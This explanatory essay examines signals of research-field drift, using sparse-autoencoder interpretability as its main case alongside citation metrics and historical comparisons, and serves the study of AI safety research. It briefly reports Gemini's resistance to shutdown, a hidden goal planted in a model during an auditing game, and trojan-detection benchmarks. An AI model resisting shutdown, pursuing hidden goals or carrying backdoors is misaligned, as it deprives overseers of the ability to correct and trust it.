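Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains after the faulty records are removed, and the changes in language don't depend on those records. Some of the decline may well be real, but the headline figure of more than 90% is no longer a reliable estimate of its size, and a fall in the index would be weak evidence that any single field has stalled. Reference lists have also grown longer, which can lower the score because later papers have more chances to cite at least one of the same works.

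When applied to fields, the index also failed to help predict which research topics would take off. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) averaged the index over each topic's articles, using about 398 million citation links, for topics that its own detection method had already flagged. The index did no better than chance, even when calculated from all the citations known today. The researchers point out that an article that builds on earlier work can still belong to a topic that is about to take off.

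The researchers don't blame the inventors of the index, who designed it for articles and never claimed it could date the birth of a topic. In the same study, they tried 262 other statistics and 1,320 pairs of them, and none worked nearly as well as their own method. Because a search this wide is bound to succeed sometimes by luck, they checked their main result against a model of what chance alone could produce.

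### Forecasting the collapse of a bubble

In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) make a more direct attempt to predict trouble. They compare overhyped research to a financial bubble, in which people keep buying because others are buying. They reason that a sound finding should spread to researchers who have no connection with the people who made it. If only a close circle cites a finding, its popularity may be fragile.

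One study measured a "diffusion index" for 28,504 biomedical subfields, using nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations. A computer model placed researchers on one map according to who works with whom, and papers on another according to the diseases, genes and other biological subjects they study. The index is the average distance on each map between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them over two years. The study counted 4,480 subfields as "collapsed" because their citations over two years fell so sharply, compared with expectations, that the change was among the worst 0.5% in the data.

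Low diffusion among researchers predicted collapse a year ahead. Subfields one standard deviation below the average for this diffusion had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above it, after adjustment for factors such as the subfield's size and growth. Diffusion across subjects mattered less, which makes sense, because a breast cancer treatment can be good without working against heart disease. Subfields dominated by star scientists were also more likely to collapse.

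The researchers illustrate the pattern with a 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group, which claimed that the human heart contains stem cells that might repair it. Its citations rose quickly but came from a small circle of researchers. Researchers outside Anversa's network later questioned the work, and journals retracted more than 30 related papers amid claims of data fabrication. By contrast, an early paper on cancer immunotherapy gained attention slowly, spread widely and contributed to a Nobel Prize. The researchers chose both cases knowing how they had ended, so the evidence for the pattern comes from the large sample.

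Close-knit subfields have 74% higher odds of collapse, but most would still survive. Suppose a widely spread subfield has a 1% chance of collapse each year. Over ten years, its chance of collapse would be about 10%, compared with about 16% for a close-knit subfield. A funder who closed every close-knit subfield would be wrong about five times in six, even if every collapse were deserved.

Funders seem to make the opposite mistake. In more than 80% of the collapsed subfields, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six by the end of 2019. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that funding follows scientific opinion only after a long lag. But some of the grants may have gone to people with good reason to continue. In heart regeneration, for example, the scandal hurt the work of careful researchers who had found mechanisms that others could reproduce.

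### Attention and distance

All four citation studies measure what researchers pay attention to and how quickly that changes. None of them includes the field's goal, so they can't measure how far the field is from reaching it. Suppose laboratories worldwide adopt the antibodies for an early cancer test, new papers replace the classics every few years, and outsiders are welcome. The field would look healthy on every measure even if the test still missed every small tumour.

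The publication record can reveal a stall more clearly when it contains results on a fixed outcome, because these show whether the best result is still improving. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) uses records of this kind. One shows how well each of 143,343 protein structures fits experimental data that researchers set aside while building it. Another contains scores for about 5.8 million entries to 2,067 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset.

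Even these records need careful reading, because progress often comes in bursts and a flat stretch may end suddenly, as it did in protein structure prediction.

Interpretability researchers published one SAE design after another during the period that Google DeepMind's team later found disappointing, so a simple count of papers would have shown growth and suggested success. Studies such as *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) look for early signs that an AI topic is about to take off, but don't judge whether the growth is deserved. The usual CD index would have come too late, because five-year scores for 2024 papers won't be complete until 2029. The diffusion index might have warned researchers in time if the same few groups were mostly citing one another, but that warning would have been about popularity, not about whether SAEs helped anyone find dangerous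 flaws. Google DeepMind's team learned more about that from its failed prediction about harmful requests.

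## Which signals could have shown the drift earlier, and how often do they mislead?

Critics were asking for tests like the one on harmful requests before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular. Three of them published doubts about mechanistic interpretability between 2021 and 2023. Many of their predictions came true and some didn't, but few researchers seem to have changed their plans because of their criticism.

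### What the critics predicted

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) set out four areas of research that could make AI safer: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". It did not include interpretability as an area. Four years later, in a comment below Google DeepMind's announcement, Hendrycks wrote that he had left it out because he doubted mechanistic interpretability. Few readers could have guessed this in 2021, because in his notes on the paper Hendrycks said only that he and his co-authors preferred specific problems, such as making models honest, to a broad call for interpretability.

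Hendrycks was blunter in 2022, in a list of open problems he wrote with Woodside. They gave "transparency" the top rating for importance and the bottom one for tractability. They wrote that researchers in the area had set goals and missed them, such as using their tools to find a function that someone else had hidden in a model. They also reported criticisms that they didn't fully endorse. One was that progress needs metrics and the area had none. Another was that interpretability is a "god of the gaps", which people expect to solve any safety problem they can't solve otherwise.

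The complaint about metrics was half right, because by 2024 the field had many metrics but hardly any that tracked its goal. The hidden function example has held up less well, because investigators in the 2025 auditing game found a hidden goal, some of them using SAEs.

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts that asked researchers to judge interpretability tools as an engineer would. By that standard, a tool should help someone predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, change the model's behaviour through guided edits, or replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job. Casper found that much of the mechanistic work relied on hand-picked examples and on toy tasks that a short program could solve. He also warned against giving a method credit for being difficult or interesting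 when a simple one works as well.

One of Casper's examples was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. He thought the idea that the neuron had several unrelated functions was a great hypothesis, but he saw no proof that anyone fully understood the neuron. The researchers had relied on computer-generated images and checked them against real photographs that activated the neuron. Casper asked why they didn't just use the photographs, since Borowski and colleagues had found in 2020 that photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses better than generated images did. In 2026, Cammarata partly blamed generated images for his own misreading of the car circuit.

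Casper also helped build a benchmark with known answers, which tested whether interpretability tools could find trojans (planted backdoors). He discussed it in May 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast. The benchmark used image classifiers, so it couldn't have tested SAEs on language models directly, but the same idea would have applied to them.

Casper was less accurate about scale. He thought mechanistic work might never reach large models, because it depended on experts to think up explanations. Within 15 months, Anthropic had applied SAEs to one of its main models, and AI agents now write many of the explanations. However, Casper had recommended automating explanations as the only mechanistic work worth prioritising. SAEs were also still not competitive on most practical tasks after they were applied to large models.

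The harshest of the three warnings came in August 2023, two months before SAEs became popular. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them. He argued that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. He expected that if a company ever found deception in one of its models, it would have done so through ordinary prompting.

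Segerie also objected to the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun, and a dangerous ability such as hacking can come from individually harmless parts. He had read Anthropic's early updates on dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, and remained unconvinced.

Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown went almost exactly as Segerie would have predicted, since reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough. His doubts about dictionary learning were also fairly well founded. But in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers learned something important by changing the model's activations, which is hard to reconcile with his general claim.

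Segerie is difficult to score fairly. He wrote that he had deliberately erred towards overly strong claims to start a discussion. Also, most ideas in a young field fail, so anyone who rejects nearly all of a long list of them will be right about many.

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described moving from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". His change of mind suggests that the critics were right to doubt the most ambitious hopes but too pessimistic about modest uses.

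### Why so little changed

The field remained popular despite the warnings. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews with people in AI safety, listed mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance as the three research directions that most excited the interviewees.

Researchers had one fairly good reason to discount the criticism. The critics had mostly judged older methods, and a new one, dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), arrived in October 2023. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from that December, opens with a sceptic who thought current work was very far from being useful. But the sceptic found the dictionary learning results mildly encouraging and thought it was hard to be confident that a new field wouldn't work. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier he would have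 named superposition as the most important open problem. He was now looking ahead to "the next five hurdles". Anyone who thought SAEs had largely dealt with superposition must have found the complaints of 2023 out of date.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, lists earlier methods that also raised hopes and then faded, such as images generated from neurons in 2015 and saliency maps. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, did one task. The parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly, but each new method gave people a reason to discount earlier failures.

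The list includes only disappointments, and Hendrycks promotes a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. His preference has some support, because the steering vectors that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closely related to that approach.

Hendrycks also blames prestige. In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, he accused the AI safety community of "genius worship", especially of Olah. Several people disagreed, and one replied that a few people have far more impact than others, so it makes sense to pay attention to them. The accusation is hard to test because Olah was famous for results that people admired, so their trust in him is hard to separate from their trust in the results.

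Researchers' taste in techniques probably mattered as well. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, including its own, are strongly biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying ones. Linear probes are neither, so researchers had little desire to find out that probes worked better.

The warnings were also too general to be much help. A team that is told its whole field is badly evaluated may agree and still not know which experiment to run next. In May 2024, Casper was more specific: he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. He gave the highest, 99%, to the prediction that people would look at the text that activates a feature and judge whether it seemed coherent.

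The paper clearly did only the first three, according to the Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The question was whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Casper and the person who posted the question had set a threshold and a deadline for SAE research, with almost no effort and without needing anyone's permission.

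### Seven signals and when they appeared

The boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) started in October 2023, when Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" extracted readable features from a one-layer language model. In March 2025, 17 months later, Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its work on SAEs. Its team had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable. Google DeepMind says the first six months showed that nothing broke when SAEs were applied to large models, but taught it little about whether that hope was realistic.

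The table lists seven signals of drift, with rough estimates of how much effort each check takes and when someone could first have run it for SAEs.

| Signal | How to check | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal has no threshold or date | Read the main papers | An hour | October 2023 |
| Nobody has said what would make them stop | Ask the team | One conversation | October 2023 |
| Nobody has replicated a founding example | Look for a second case | A few days | October 2023 |
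| There is no strong baseline | Try a linear probe or a prompt on the same task | A few days | Early 2024 |
| There is no randomised control | Train an SAE on a randomised copy of the network | As much as the first SAE | Early 2024 |
| Nobody has compared internal scores with results on tasks | Score many SAEs on both | Several weeks | April 2024 |
| Nobody outside the field uses the method | Ask people who train and audit models | A few emails | October 2024 |

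Six of the seven checks were therefore possible by April 2024, when those six unproductive months ended. Acting on them then could have saved Google DeepMind's team up to 11 months.

In October 2023, a team could have set a simple stopping condition, such as "If no SAE has beaten a linear probe by next April on a task we choose now, we will halve our effort." Google DeepMind's two-week limit is a similar condition with a shorter deadline.

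The founding example was the car circuit, and nobody seems to have published another like it. Cammarata says that recursive generalisation, the explanation he now prefers, first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on, which people then forgot. A few days of searching the literature could have turned up both facts, but they would not have shown which explanation was right. Cammarata's team needed AI agents and retrained networks to determine that.

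The table gives early 2024 as the earliest date for a fair comparison because people had SAEs for better models by then. Strong baselines already existed in 2023, since linear probes are much older than SAEs, but Anthropic's first SAEs were trained on a tiny network that was not useful for practical tasks.

Only the randomised control would have been reassuring at first, because the automated ratings passed it on Anthropic's one-layer network. They often failed it later on larger networks, so a field should repeat its controls whenever it moves to a different kind of system.

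Comparing internal scores with task results requires several designs, and researchers got a second one, the Gated SAE, in April 2024. Making this comparison soon afterwards would have produced mixed evidence, because Gao and colleagues found that bigger SAEs also did better on several other measures.

A lack of outside users means little when a method is new. Anyone who applied this test in October 2023 would have rejected SAEs, which were then only a month old. The lack of users starts to be informative after a year, and after several years it is hard to explain away. Segerie made this point about GradCAM, a type of saliency map from 2016, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, where he said he had never seen anyone in industry use it.

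### Neural networks before 2012

A list of signals like this is easy to write after a field has disappointed people. A harder test is to apply it to a field that looked stalled and then succeeded.

Neural networks are the best-known example. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks couldn't learn some simple patterns, and interest fell. Interest recovered in the 1980s, when researchers showed how to train networks with several layers, but fell again around 2000. By then many researchers preferred support vector machines, which had a tidier theory and often did at least as well.

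In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Almost all leading AI systems now use neural networks.

If a funder had checked the seven signals in 2009, two of them would clearly have counted against neural networks. The goal, roughly to build machines that learn to see and understand, had no threshold or date, and the researchers who persisted had not announced what would make them stop.

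A randomised control would have looked even worse. That year Yann LeCun's group reported that a network with random filters (the parts that detect patterns in an image) recognised almost 63% of the pictures in a standard set of objects, while a network with learned filters recognised just over 65%. The gap was probably small because the set had only about 30 training pictures for each kind of object, too few for learning to show its value. AlexNet had 1.2 million training pictures in total. A critic who saw the small gap could easily have concluded that the learning hardly mattered.

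The other four signals would have been reassuring:

- Researchers routinely compared neural networks with support vector machines and other strong baselines.
- The usual score was the share of new images or digits a network got right, which was close to a task people cared about.
- Many laboratories had trained networks to read handwriting, so the early successes did not depend on one example.
- Banks had used neural networks to read cheques since the 1990s.

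Neural networks would therefore have shown three of the seven signals in 2009, while SAEs showed six by mid-2024. The four signals that neural networks lacked all concern contact with other people's tasks, methods and laboratories, so they may be more trustworthy than the other three. However, this is only one case, and its outcome is already known.

The list also leaves out what misled people about neural networks. In fair comparisons, the networks did no better than the alternatives on many tasks of the time. A funder who supported only methods that beat the baseline would have dropped them. That would have been a mistake, because data and computing power were about to grow enormously.

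Researchers could have trained the neural network and the baseline on a tenth of the data, then a third, then all of it. If the network was behind but catching up, that would have been a hint that it might overtake the baseline with more data. The same check would suit SAEs on some tasks, but it could not have shown much potential for them on Google DeepMind's harmful requests, where the linear probe left almost no room for improvement.

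The failure of a founding example can mislead, because the field may still succeed. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large metal cylinders to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein predicted. Other laboratories built similar detectors and found nothing. A funder who concluded that the whole field had failed would have missed the first real detection, which the LIGO observatory made in 2015 by a different method. Similarly, if Cammarata is right about the car circuit, that weakens the case for SAEs without showing that networks are impossible to understand.

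An earlier version of LIGO ran between 2002 and 2010 without detecting a gravitational wave, so a count of its discoveries would have stayed at zero for eight years. But its physicists could calculate how strong a wave had to be for their instruments to detect it, and how much the instruments had to improve. They also had colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data, and the team found one in 2010. A long run without success is much less worrying when researchers know roughly how far they have to go, as these physicists and the entrants in the protein contests did.

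### How much should one signal change your mind?

How often a signal misleads depends on how common it is in healthy fields as well as in drifting ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 30 out of 100 fields are drifting, and that a missing baseline appears in 80% of the drifting fields and 40% of the healthy ones.

The signal then appears in 24 of the 30 drifting fields and in 28 of the 70 healthy ones. If you see it in a field, the chance that the field is drifting is:

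24 / (24 + 28) ≈ 46%

That is well above the original 30%, but the field is still more likely to be healthy. A funder who closed every field with this signal would close more healthy fields than drifting ones.

Now suppose you find a second signal that is just as common and is independent of the first, which means that knowing about one tells you nothing more about the other once you know whether the field is drifting. Both signals appear in 80% × 80% = 64% of drifting fields and in 40% × 40% = 16% of healthy ones:

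(0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.16) ≈ 63%

If all seven signals were like this and a field showed every one, the same calculation would give 98%. That figure is too high because the signals are not independent.

Some of these signals nearly imply each other. A team whose goal has no threshold will find it hard to say which result would make it stop. A team that has never tried its method on a practical task can't have compared it with a baseline on that task, and can't know whether its internal scores predict success there. Another common reason signals appear together is that the field is young. A field in its first year usually has no outside users and has replicated very little, whether or not it will succeed.

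Suppose each signal is as common as before, but the two tend to occur together. Among fields that show the first signal, 90% of the drifting ones and 75% of the healthy ones also show the second. Both signals then appear in 72% of drifting fields and 30% of healthy ones. The chance that a field with both signals is drifting is now about 51% instead of 63%, only five percentage points higher than with the first signal alone.

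It therefore makes sense to look for signals with different causes. If a method fails a randomised control and engineers who tried it have also given it up, that is stronger evidence of drift than three signs that its goal is vague.

With these numbers, a reassuring result is more informative than a warning. The signal is missing from 6 of the 30 drifting fields and 42 of the 70 healthy ones, so a field without it has a 12.5% chance of drift, down from 30%. A funder therefore has good reason to worry less when a team can show a fair comparison with a strong baseline.

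Researchers could replace the invented numbers with real ones. They might pick 100 research programmes from 15 years ago at random and give their early papers to people who don't know what happened next. These readers would note which signals were present, and others would judge separately whether each programme had come closer to its goal. The work would be tedious and some judgements would be disputed, but it would show which signals are worth checking.

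Until then, a signal justifies running a test but is weak grounds for closing a field. Most of the tests take days or weeks, whereas wrongly closing a field in 2009 could have prevented or delayed AlexNet.

### Would better rules help?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes making checks routine. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a small network did the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Anyone who wanted to rely on either explanation had no way to know this beforehand.

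They propose a public website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and keep adding to them after a paper comes out. Advice that proves useful would become guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. They give some simple examples:

| Problem | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fits only the data that inspired it | Test it on altered inputs and on data set aside beforehand |
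| Researchers show only their best examples | Use random or complete samples and report the failures |
| There is no sanity check | Run the method on a randomised network and confirm that it does worse |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Change the supposed cause and see what happens |

The website would also record what each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. This could have helped with superposition, because a page listing the evidence would have shown readers how much depended on the car circuit.

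Lan and colleagues discuss the objection that practical results are enough, so nobody needs guidelines if a model steers well. They reply that people still have to define "steering well" and check that the definition matches what happens in real use. The disagreements over steering scores support this reply. They also respond to the objection that standards stifle new ideas, saying that theirs would be minimal and that nobody should treat passing them as proof of quality.

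The bigger weakness is that most of these checks test whether a claim is true, and a field can drift while making only true claims. An SAE paper could pass all four checks in the table by reporting a real improvement in reconstruction that doesn't help anyone find a dangerous flaw. The four checks also don't test whether a simpler method works as well, or whether the goal has a threshold.

The website also has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They know that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and hope to change this with public profiles that credit people for reviews and partial results. That might work for some, but the reproducibility track at the RecSys conference suggests that it is hard to keep people interested in repeating old experiments, even when they can publish a paper about it.

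An easier remedy would be for funders to ask every project, before it starts, for a single page naming the task, the baseline, the score that would count as success and the date on which the team will stop or argue for more time. Teams would be tempted to set easy targets, so the funder could also ask a critic to suggest some. Casper's ten predictions for Anthropic's paper show that critics can do this well.

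Such a rule would need an exception for fields like neural networks in 2009. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's announcement, a commenter proposed letting a team work without a task if it could explain both why a good task is hard to find and why the research is worth doing anyway. A member of Google DeepMind's team thought this standard was reasonable, though hard to meet. LeCun's group might have met it by arguing that their networks would benefit more than other methods from larger sets of pictures. SAE researchers could have tried a similar argument in April 2024, but they would have had to explain what a smaller reconstruction error would let anyone do.
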